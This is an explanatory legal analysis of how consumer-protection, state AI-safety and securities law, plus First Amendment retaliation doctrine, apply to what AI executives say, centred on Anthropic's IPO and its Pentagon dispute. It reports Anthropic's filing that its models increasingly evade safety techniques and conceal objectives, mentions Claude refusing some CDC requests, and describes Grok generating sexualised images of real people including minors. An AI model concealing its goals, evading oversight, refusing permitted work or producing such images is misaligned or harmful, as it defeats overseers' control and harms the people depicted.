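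FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has publicly accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into demanding rules that would act as a "moat" against smaller competitors, according to Walker. He was objecting to warnings about danger, whereas the states accuse OpenAI of reassuring people too much. It would be hard for the FTC to build a deception case on his complaint, because a warning meant to influence lawmakers is political speech and is unlikely to persuade many people to buy a chatbot. Still, his comment suggests that he is paying attention to what executives say.

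If the FTC found deception, it usually couldn't fine a company for a first offence. It would more likely seek an order forbidding the company to misrepresent its safety again. Once the order was in place, the chief executive's interviews would be much riskier, because each breach can cost more than $50,000.

### Laws about statements on AI risk

California and New York have gone further and passed laws on what AI developers say about catastrophic risk. *California SB 53* (2025) prohibits a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most powerful models, from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier ...". The ban also covers statements about how the company manages that risk. Large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and may not mislead people about whether they are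 following it.

New York adopted similar wording when it amended its RAISE Act. The earlier version forbade developers only to "knowingly" make false or materially misleading statements in documents produced under the Act, according to the National Law Review. That rule would not have covered remarks on a podcast. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) summarizes the amended version as banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, without mentioning documents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendment as bringing the law closer to California's and possibly making it easier for companies to comply in both states. The amendment probably also made the law stricter for executives who often speak in public.

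Both laws apply to statements by a developer, which is normally a company. A chief executive who describes his company's model in an interview is probably speaking for the company, but it is less clear whether he is doing so in an essay on his personal website. No court is known to have decided this question.

"Catastrophic risk" also has a narrow meaning. The New York State Senate text defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring "more than fifty people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. California uses the same thresholds. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for depressed teenagers would therefore fall outside both laws, however many teenagers it misled.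 The states would have to rely on ordinary consumer-protection law.

Altman's line about the end of the world would probably fall outside consumer protection laws too, because it wasn't about any particular model. An executive would be much closer to breaking the law if he said, "We've tested our new model and it can't help anyone make a pathogen," when the tests had shown that it could.

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains.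 His order can't undo a state law without a court ruling or an act of Congress.

The penalties are small relative to large AI companies' revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. According to BillTrack50, New York's limits are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that barely qualifies as large under California's law takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion, roughly the scale of the biggest AI companies, takes in that much in less than 11 minutes.

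If a chief executive repeated a false claim in several interviews, the company could face several penalties under California's SB 53, but even a hundred violations would cost it at most $100 million. Florida's limit is $10,000 per violation, but the total could be much higher if a court counted each misled user as a separate violation. ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, and a million violations would bring the maximum to $10 billion. A judge would be very unlikely to impose that much, but the possibility gives Florida more power in settlement talks than California has under SB 53.

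The false-statement rule may matter more for what it lets the attorney general investigate, and for the embarrassment of a public accusation, than for its fines. A formal finding that a company had misled people about catastrophic risk would complicate its sales to governments and banks.

### Does the rule reward silence?

Companies can object that a law against misleading statements punishes the ones that discuss risks, since an executive who never mentions the risks of his models can't say anything false about them. Suppose a chief executive is asked whether her company's next model could help terrorists. She could inform the public by giving her honest view, that she thinks the chance is small but the tests are crude. Her lawyer would prefer her to say that the company takes safety seriously, which tells the public almost nothing.

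California's law partly meets this objection by exempting a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". If her honest answer was a sensible reading of the tests she had seen, it should be exempt even if the model later turns out to be dangerous. A statement must meet both conditions. An executive who sincerely believes his model is harmless, but has never asked for the test results, may have spoken in good faith without being reasonable.

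The law also requires companies to disclose some information, so a company can't escape it by having its chief executive stop giving interviews. A large developer has to publish a framework and, when it releases a new frontier model, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a developer can be penalised for making a false statement, failing to publish a required document or not complying with its own framework.

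A company can still write a framework that promises very little. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI denied this and said that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Ambiguous rules make it harder to prove that a company broke them or that its claims of compliance are false. Researchers have begun to study the separate question of whether companies keep their commitments.

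The First Amendment may also protect some candid speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals, so even a false statement has some protection when it isn't part of a fraud or a sale. A company could argue that its chief executive's views on AI risk are political speech. That argument would be stronger for an essay about humanity's future than for a claim about recent test results.

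These rules probably discourage careless reassurance more than honest warnings. Executives who want to warn people can usually say what they have seen and how sure they are, and the exception protects such statements. The bigger loss may be in unscripted conversation. Lawyers tend to advise against any remark that someone might have to defend later, and published documents rarely contain the doubts an executive admits to an interviewer. There is no good evidence yet of how much executives have changed what they say.

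### Musk's posts about Grok

In the last days of 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less. Some of the pictures were of children. Musk answered a few edits of famous people, including one of himself, with laughing emojis. On 3 January 2026 he wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. On 14 January he said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, "literally zero", and that it would refuse to produce anything illegal.

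Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. Neither cited Musk's posts when announcing its investigation. Ofcom referred to reports of the images and to X's reply to its questions, and the Commission wanted to know whether X had assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features. A Commission spokesman had earlier mocked the name of Grok's "spicy mode," telling reporters, "This is not spicy. This is illegal." He was attacking the product's marketing, and no known decision by either regulator relies on anything Musk posted.

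The regulators hardly needed his posts, because both laws concern what a platform does. X had to assess the risk of illegal images, reduce that risk and remove the images quickly, and its records would show whether it had. X could still have broken the law by skipping the risk assessment, even if Musk's posts had been accurate. The maximum fines are also far higher than California's, at 10 percent of worldwide revenue in Britain and 6 percent in the EU.

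Musk's posts would get more attention under the FTC's test. His claim that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal was specific, concerned safety and came from the head of the company that sold it. His "literally zero" was narrower than it sounds, since it covered only naked images he knew of. Many of the pictures that worried regulators showed children in underwear or swimwear. A reasonable parent could still have understood him to mean that Grok wasn't making sexual images of children, and under the 1983 letter a company is responsible for a false meaning that reasonable people take from its words.

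## Securities law: what leaders may say when a company sells shares

Investors may rely on a chief executive's claim that a chatbot is safe, and US law lets them sue if the claim was false and cost them money. When a company first sells shares to the public, the law also limits what its leaders may say before the sale, even if it is true.

### The three phases of an offering

The limits on what leaders may say come from the Securities Act of 1933, which Congress passed after the 1929 crash. Congress wanted people to judge a new share by its prospectus, the main part of the S-1, instead of by the publicity around it.

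The pre-filing phase starts when a company decides to sell shares and ends when it publicly files its S-1. During this phase, the company may not offer shares to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, reads "offer" broadly enough to include an interview that raises interest in the company, even if it doesn't mention the shares.

Rule 135 allows a company to publish a short notice that it plans an offering, but not to name its banks or praise its prospects. Anthropic (2026) used the rule on 1 June in a seven-sentence announcement. The company wrote that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, that it had not set a price or number of shares, that the offering would depend on market conditions, and that the notice was not an offer to sell. If Dario Amodei had claimed in a post that day that Claude was about to become the most valuable product in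 history, the SEC could have treated his post as an illegal offer.

A confidential draft doesn't count as a filing, so Anthropic stayed in this strictest phase for nearly five more months. Even in this phase, SEC rules protect a company's usual factual announcements to customers and allow it to sound out large institutional investors in private. The rules protect essays and interviews less clearly, and lawyers generally tell executives not to write or give them more often than before.

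The waiting period runs from the public filing until the SEC declares the S-1 effective. Leaders may now pitch the shares in meetings and hand out a preliminary prospectus, but the company can't sell the shares yet. Written sales material, which can include a magazine interview with the chief executive, must meet SEC rules. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company that began with a confidential draft must publish its S-1 at least 15 days before its roadshow, the round of presentations to investors. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October and set a price range 15 days later, with plans to raise around $61 billion, as Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO* reported.

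Once the SEC has declared the S-1 effective, the company can sell its shares. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Trading began the next day. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the total raised at $81.3 billion, which beat SpaceX's June record of $75 billion.

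Leaders usually stay careful for another 25 days. Dealers must still give the prospectus to buyers of a newly listed share during that time, and a careless remark in an interview could suggest that the prospectus left something out. For Anthropic, that extends the quiet period to mid-December 2026.

### Google's founders in *Playboy*

If a company breaks these rules, the SEC can delay the offering. Buyers may also be able to return their shares within a year and get their money back with interest.

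Google took that second risk seriously in 2004. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave *Playboy* an interview in April, shortly before Google filed its S-1. The magazine published it in August, days before the shares went on sale. Google then reprinted the whole interview as an appendix to its prospectus, so that investors would read it alongside the company's warnings. It also told investors that it might have to buy back shares if a court found that the interview had broken the law.

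The reprint made an informal statement part of Google's prospectus, and Google accepted the same liability for it as for the rest of the document. A refund benefits buyers only when the share price falls. Google sold the shares at $85 and they closed at about $100 on the first day, so buyers had no reason to ask for their money back.

The SEC relaxed the rules in 2005. If a journalist publishes an interview during the waiting period, the company can now often comply by filing the text with the SEC within four business days. An interview given before the public filing, as the founders' was, is still risky.

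### What investors have to prove

After the sale, the main question is whether anyone misled investors. The broadest anti-fraud rule, SEC Rule 10b-5, covers any public statement that investors are likely to act on, including posts and podcasts. An investor who sues under the rule must prove that the statement was false or misleading, that it was material, that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about it, and that the investor relied on it and lost money because of it.

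Suppose the head of a listed AI company tells a podcast host in January, "Every outside lab that tested our new model passed it." The model had failed one lab's test. The shares trade at $100. In March a newspaper reports the failed test, and the price drops to $80 on a day when the whole market falls 5 percent.

The remark was false. Under the Supreme Court's test, it was material if a reasonable investor would probably have thought the failed test significantly changed the "total mix" of information. The sharp fall in the share price suggests that many investors did. An investor who bought at $100 needn't have heard the podcast, because courts generally presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects the company's public statements and that buyers rely on the price. But she can recover only the loss the false remark caused. About $5 of the $20 drop came from the wider market, so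 on 1,000 shares she might recover $15,000 instead of $20,000.

Intent is often the hardest part to prove. Congress requires investors to state facts in their complaint that create a "strong inference" of intent before they can demand internal documents. The investors have a good case if the chief executive had read the lab's report in December, but they may lose if her safety team had kept it from her, even though she was wrong.

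Investors can also prove that a remark was false and reckless and still lose. In August 2018 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share, with "funding secured". The SEC sued over the posts, and his settlement required lawyers to review some later ones. In a separate suit by investors, a judge ruled before trial that the claim about funding was untrue and that Musk had been reckless. The jury had to decide whether the claim was material and had caused losses, and in February 2023 it found for Musk.

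Investors have a much easier case if the false statement is in the S-1, because section 11 of the Securities Act doesn't require them to prove that anyone meant to deceive them or, usually, that they relied on the statement. If the claim about outside labs had appeared in a prospectus, the company could be liable even if everyone there had believed it. To avoid liability, the chief executive, who must sign the S-1, would have to show that she had investigated the claim properly.

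A podcast isn't part of the S-1, so section 11 doesn't cover it, but lawyers can still use it as evidence that the prospectus left something out.

### Why forecasts are riskier in a first offering

A 1995 law gives extra protection to predictions by companies that already file public reports. Investors generally can't sue over a forecast if the company identified it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. Even without warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false.

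Congress excluded first public offerings from this safe harbour. The usual explanation is that a new company has no history of public reports that investors can check its forecasts against, and is strongly tempted to exaggerate while it is selling shares. The company can't rely on the statute, but courts can still consider its warnings under an older doctrine.

Amodei's statements during Anthropic's roadshow were fairly safe legally. In a video for investors, he said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). He also said that the company had to manage the technology's risks carefully. The forecast is conditional and too vague to test. A prediction of next year's revenue in the same video would have been much riskier. Now that Anthropic is listed, the safe harbour can cover its future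 forecasts, but not those it used to sell shares in the IPO.

### Cruise, GitLab and Tesla

Investors have begun to bring these claims over AI. They filed seven AI-related suits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first nine months of 2025, according to *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026). Pao, Waxman and Piroli are lawyers at Cooley, a firm that advises companies, and they discuss three rulings from 2025 mainly as lessons in how to avoid being sued.

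General Motors investors alleged that the company had exaggerated how ready its subsidiary Cruise's driverless cars were for a paid taxi service. In October 2023, one of the cars had struck a pedestrian and dragged her. In March 2025, a federal court in Michigan dismissed the claims over phrases such as "fully driverless" and "truly driverless". But it didn't reject the challenge to the company's statement that the cars had achieved "Level 4 autonomy" on the grounds that the statement was clearly true or too vague. Level 4 is an engineering standard for cars that drive without human help under defined conditions, and the judge couldn't tell at that stage whether Cruise's cars met it.

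Engineers can test a car against a published standard, but they can't easily test whether it is "truly" driverless. This difference helps explain the result, which is odd because most people would take the two descriptions to mean about the same thing. An AI executive who says that a model meets a named safety standard takes a similar risk, because that claim can also be tested.

In August 2025, a judge in California dismissed a suit against GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, over its claims about AI features. The judge found that the statements were forecasts or puffery, partly because GitLab's leaders kept saying "we believe", "we think" and "we feel". Pao and colleagues call such qualifiers "an effective defensive tool", which probably overstates their reliability. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a registration statement, that an opinion can mislead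 if the speaker doesn't hold it or leaves out important facts about its basis. GitLab's investors also had a weak case, since none of the three former employees they quoted could name a feature that had fallen short.

In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by investors over what Tesla and Musk had said about self-driving technology between 2019 and 2023. The investors challenged claims about how safe the cars were, what they could do and when they would become fully autonomous. The court found that Musk had said only that people could drive more safely with the technology's help, and that it still needed "a fully attentive driver". Tesla had also warned that the technology was "highly complex", which made ordinary optimism a more likely explanation for the missed deadlines than fraud.

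Musk had made a stronger safety claim in 2016, as the Huang family's lawyers knew, but it fell outside the period these investors sued over. Investors also have a harder task than the *Benavides* plaintiffs, because they have to show that he knowingly or recklessly misled them. The *Benavides* plaintiffs could use his remarks to show what drivers expected of the car.

No jury considered the evidence in any of these rulings, but they suggest that a company is safest when its leaders are vague, express beliefs or add warnings. Pao and colleagues expect some companies to choose vagueness, which they call unfortunate. The Tesla case gives some support to precision as a better approach, because Musk's defence depended on exactly what he had and hadn't claimed.

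### What Anthropic told investors

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 cover threats to the business, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people "within our organization" share this concern.

Amodei had been blunter. On a podcast in 2023, he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10 and 25 percent. Nolan describes this as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's description could include people misusing AI, and it needn't mean extinction. Even so, an investor learns much more about the size of the danger from that range than from "could".

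In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10 percent, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). The State of AI, a commentary site, pointed out that if Anthropic played down the risk in its S-1, Evan Hubinger, one of its senior safety researchers, would be on record contradicting it.

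An investor would still struggle to base a lawsuit on the omission of Amodei's percentage estimate. His candour on podcasts helps protect Anthropic, because the estimate had been public for three years. It was therefore already part of the total mix of information, and it would be hard to argue that the company had hidden it.

The S-1 is more useful than his estimate for understanding how things might go wrong. Anthropic wrote that its models produce a growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It said its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also warned that the insurance industry as a whole might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

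Anthropic also treated its leaders' public remarks as a business risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its "public positions, stated values, policy advocacy, or statements by our executives" have attracted criticism from influential politicians. The company said the consequences could include investigations, selective enforcement that similar competitors might not face, and worse treatment in government contracts or visa decisions. It didn't name President Trump, who had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel". Nolan reports that Amodei's own reputation is also among the risks, presumably because so many people identify the company with him.

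Anthropic told investors that the statements had attracted criticism, which nobody disputes, and that they might lead to official action. It did not say that any particular remark had caused an investigation. Anthropic has a stake in the subject because it is arguing in court that the Pentagon punished it for speaking. It told investors that it still expects to speak out about AI policy.

### Do the warnings bind Anthropic to anything?

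Close readers disagree about how candid Anthropic's filing is. Nolan suggests that it may contain the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company preparing to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. They differ because they use different standards, as the warnings are extraordinary for a prospectus but mild for Anthropic.

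Section 11 is the main reason to take statements in an S-1 seriously. A podcast guest can give an alarming estimate with few legal consequences, but a company that misdescribes a risk in its S-1 may have to compensate investors. Even a warning can be misleading. In a 2021 case against Google's parent, Alphabet, the Ninth Circuit held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Alphabet had discovered a privacy fault in its social network, Google+, and hadn't disclosed it. It later settled for $350 million. If Anthropic already knew that a misaligned model had seriously damaged its safety research, its statement that this "could" happen might also be misleading.

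But a warning also protects the company that gives it. Tesla's warnings helped it in the Ninth Circuit, and a buyer who reads 94 pages about what might go wrong will find it hard to claim surprise. Companies therefore have good reason to list every danger their lawyers can think of, whether or not their leaders worry about it. Including extinction in the list is some evidence that Anthropic takes it seriously, since most companies wouldn't want the word associated with their shares, but the evidence would be stronger if the warning had no legal benefit.

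Securities law is also a poor tool for the largest risks. It rests on the assumption that the worst outcome is financial, as The State of AI argues, and if AI caused human extinction, no shareholders would be left to sue. Liability could matter for smaller incidents, such as a model that escapes Anthropic's control and does enough damage to lower the share price. Even then, securities law would compensate only investors, and everyone else would have to rely on other laws. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus about risks to the public.

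The warnings don't oblige Anthropic to act differently. A company can tell investors that its next model might be dangerous and then release it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that the S-1 shows who can pause a release, and advises investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. The share structure offers some protection against impatient investors. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. That would make it hard to remove leaders for being either too cautious or reckless.

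The S-1 reveals more about Anthropic's plans than about its fears. According to Mowshowitz, the company intends to use AI to improve its own AI and says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also reads the filing as accepting outside evaluators inside the company, but agreeing to other steps to slow the most advanced AI only if the whole industry joins in. Investors could sue if Anthropic had misdescribed those plans, but the plans include no promise to slow down alone.

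### The share price and the risk of a lawsuit

Anthropic's shares fell as low as $75.61 on 24 November and closed that day at $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). Someone who bought at the $83 offering price and sold at that close lost $1.09 a share, or about 1.3 percent. The price then recovered, reaching a record $123.18 on 3 December (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026).

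No investor is known to have sued over the prospectus, and at that price few would have anything to claim. Section 11 damages can't exceed the offering price and generally depend on how far the shares have fallen below it. A person who bought at $120 and sold at $90 would have lost $30 a share but could recover nothing under section 11, because $90 is above the $83 offering price. That buyer would have to sue under Rule 10b-5 and prove that someone at Anthropic had knowingly or recklessly misled the market.

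The offering price will matter for some time, because investors generally have up to three years to bring a section 11 claim, but they must sue within a year of discovering the false statement. If a safety failure pushed the shares well below $83 before late 2029, lawyers would compare the S-1 with Anthropic's internal test results from October 2026. They would also search everything Amodei and his colleagues had said in public by then for signs that they had known more than they told investors.

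## Anthropic and the Department of War: government action over public criticism

Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that its executives' remarks might lose it government business. By then it had spent seven months in court arguing that this had already happened, in a dispute with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The dispute is the clearest test so far of whether officials punished an AI company for its leader's public remarks.

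### From contract talks to a blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could choose and attack a target without a person deciding. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses".

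Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Judge Rita Lin's August 2026 order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes in detail what followed. Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. His emails were polite. On 15 January he wrote that he made his proposals "with tremendous respect and deference" for the Pentagon's expertise, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

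Both sides also argued in public. On 9 January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon AI contract, under a heading against "utopian idealism". Amodei published his long essay the same month, calling for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies", and discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. Unnamed people told reporters about the talks, and emails from both Michael and Amodei mentioned the "noise".

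Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He said he might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

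Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that in "a narrow set of cases" AI can undermine democratic values. He also wrote that some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth posted on X about an hour later. He accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", ordered the Pentagon to designate it a supply chain risk and told military contractors to stop all business with the company. The Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months.

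Michael dated his four-page risk assessment Monday, 2 March, three days after Hegseth's Friday post. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### How Amodei's words became evidence

Amodei's essay takes up 88 pages of the administrative record that the Pentagon gave Judge Lin, and his New York Times interview takes up 49. Michael's assessment shows that officials used Amodei's public remarks as a reason for the government's action, which the presence of the two documents in the record would not show on its own.

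Michael wrote in his assessment that the risk from Anthropic had grown in stages. He said the company first insisted on terms stricter than the law and asked for an approval role in military operations. It then exploited the talks for its own public relations, he said, and behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Finally, its leaders questioned the use of Claude during active operations. He also cited "the public statements of Anthropic's CEO" as a ground for distrust. Judge Lin found that his assessment was the only analysis behind the designation she reviewed. Officials had therefore relied on Amodei's public remarks, and the two courts had to decide whether those remarks had caused the punishment.

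The government later tried to use a leaked memo that Amodei had sent to staff on 27 February, as OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract. In the memo, he dismissed OpenAI's agreed safeguards as "safety theater" and called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "just straight up lies". The Information, a technology news site, published the memo on 4 March, and Michael cited it in a sworn declaration on 17 March. Judge Lin did not rely on the memo to explain the designation, which doesn't mention it.

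Amodei reportedly apologised for the memo's tone. Judge Lin's order doesn't mention an apology, which would have come too late to affect the March decision. In the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas's account of what caused the exclusion ends on 3 March, before the leak. But Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the Pentagon reviewed its decision and reaffirmed it on 3 June. Officials knew about the memo by then, and it could have made them less willing to change their minds.

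### What a retaliation claim requires

The First Amendment prohibits the government from punishing people for protected speech, even by doing something it could lawfully do for another reason. Anthropic had to persuade Judge Lin that its speech was protected, that the speech was a substantial motive for the government's response, and that the response would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking again. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.

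If a city cancels a caterer's contract the day after the caterer's owner criticizes the mayor on local radio, the timing suggests retaliation. The city can still win in court if it shows that the kitchen had just failed a hygiene inspection and that the city drops every caterer who fails one.

Suppose the owner went on the radio to explain why he wouldn't serve the breakfasts the city wanted, and criticised the mayor for asking. The city's lawyers would say the city cancelled because of the breakfasts, and the owner's lawyers would say it was because of the criticism. The date of the broadcast can't show which explanation is right, because he refused and criticised at the same time. Amodei's statement of 26 February creates the same difficulty, since it was both a refusal and a criticism.

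The government has more freedom when it acts as an employer or a customer. Courts then weigh the speaker's rights against the government's interest in running its operations well. This test comes from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a case about a teacher who criticised his school board.

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

On 27 August 2026, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She readily found that the speech was protected, because limits on military AI are a matter of public concern. She rejected the government's argument that statements connected to a contract negotiation can't count as protected speech.

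The government also did not dispute that its actions would deter an ordinary speaker. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries about those actions. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI warned that experts would stop debating the technology's risks openly.

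Judge Lin relied heavily on officials' informal statements to decide what had motivated the government. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump had attacked its politics. Both had accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been courteous and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon replace the company. She also noted that officials had announced the punishment on social media before beginning the process the law requires. That made little sense, she wrote, unless they wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

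Her reading of "strong-arm" is open to doubt. Trump complained that Anthropic wanted to force the military to obey its "Terms of Service", which sounds like an objection to the contract. She also wrote that Michael had found a supply chain risk "principally" because of Anthropic's publicity, although the other stages he listed concerned contract terms or military operations. But Anthropic had to prove only that its speech was a substantial motive, and Michael's assessment is strong evidence of that, because he wrote that the company had become more dangerous partly because of how it behaved in the press, which officials rarely put in writing.

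The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without commenting publicly. Judge Lin didn't believe this. The Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for two years, and in that time had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and praised Claude. She found no mention in the record of a supply chain risk before the dispute became public.

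Officials also had not acted as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that the military needed Claude, and Michael was still trying to agree on a contract the day after the designation. By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with advanced cybersecurity abilities.

Judge Lin also used one of the government's filings against it. Its lawyers had written that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She reasoned that if this was the real fear, Anthropic couldn't have escaped punishment by signing the clause. The filing weakens the government's claim that the contract explains everything. But her conclusion is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's threat to Amodei on 24 February that he would designate Anthropic only if it refused the clause.

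The judge declined to apply the more lenient *Pickering* test, because a customer doesn't normally ban a supplier from the whole government or tell other companies to boycott it. She added that Anthropic would have won under that test too. At the hearing, the government's lawyer wouldn't say whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President.

Several of her other conclusions would stand even if a higher court rejected her view on speech. The designation she reviewed rests on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that Congress was concerned with covert acts, and that a supplier who argues openly about its terms isn't an adversary. The government conceded that Hegseth had no power to order the boycott.

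Michael's main technical fear also proved unfounded. He had written that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it to the Pentagon, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it himself while negotiating the contract.

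### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under section 4713 of title 41, part of a supply chain security law that Congress passed in 2018. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion had harmed the company. But he found "no causal connection between the two", according to the passage reprinted by Reason.

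Judge Katsas relied on the Pentagon's long tolerance of Anthropic's views and on Hegseth's post. He thought such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether officials have acted lawfully, and he wrote that the post was in any case mainly about Anthropic's refusal to sign. Hegseth had complained of "how not to do business" with the Pentagon and had demanded unrestricted access to Claude for every lawful purpose. Katsas did not address Michael's complaint about the press in that passage, and that complaint is harder to explain as a point about contract terms.

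His conclusion was not very surprising, since all three judges on the panel had already described Anthropic's refusal as "the impetus for the determination" in their April order, as reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy.

Amodei's words also helped the government in a way unrelated to his criticism. The D.C. Circuit based its account of Claude's values and personality partly on what he had written. In a January essay explaining how to make AI safer, he wrote that Anthropic trains Claude on a set of principles, which the company calls a constitution, and that this leads to "a coherent, wholesome, and balanced psychology".

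The majority treated the values that Anthropic trains into Claude as part of the risk. Judge Katsas wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In the majority's view, the Pentagon therefore had reason to doubt that Claude would perform as needed. Judge Lin described one such case, in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. But the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

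Judge Katsas thought the essay had not provoked the exclusion, but he quoted it to help describe the product that justified the exclusion. The quotation was very unlikely to have been decisive, because he also had a similar account from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Still, it shows how a remark can mean different things to different audiences. Hearing that a chatbot has good values may please a parent but make a general wonder whether it will follow orders.

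Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the statute did not authorise the exclusion. She therefore did not rule on the question of speech. Whitford (2026) reports in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* that she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. Of the four judges who have ruled in the two cases, one has found retaliation, two have rejected that claim and Henderson has not decided it.

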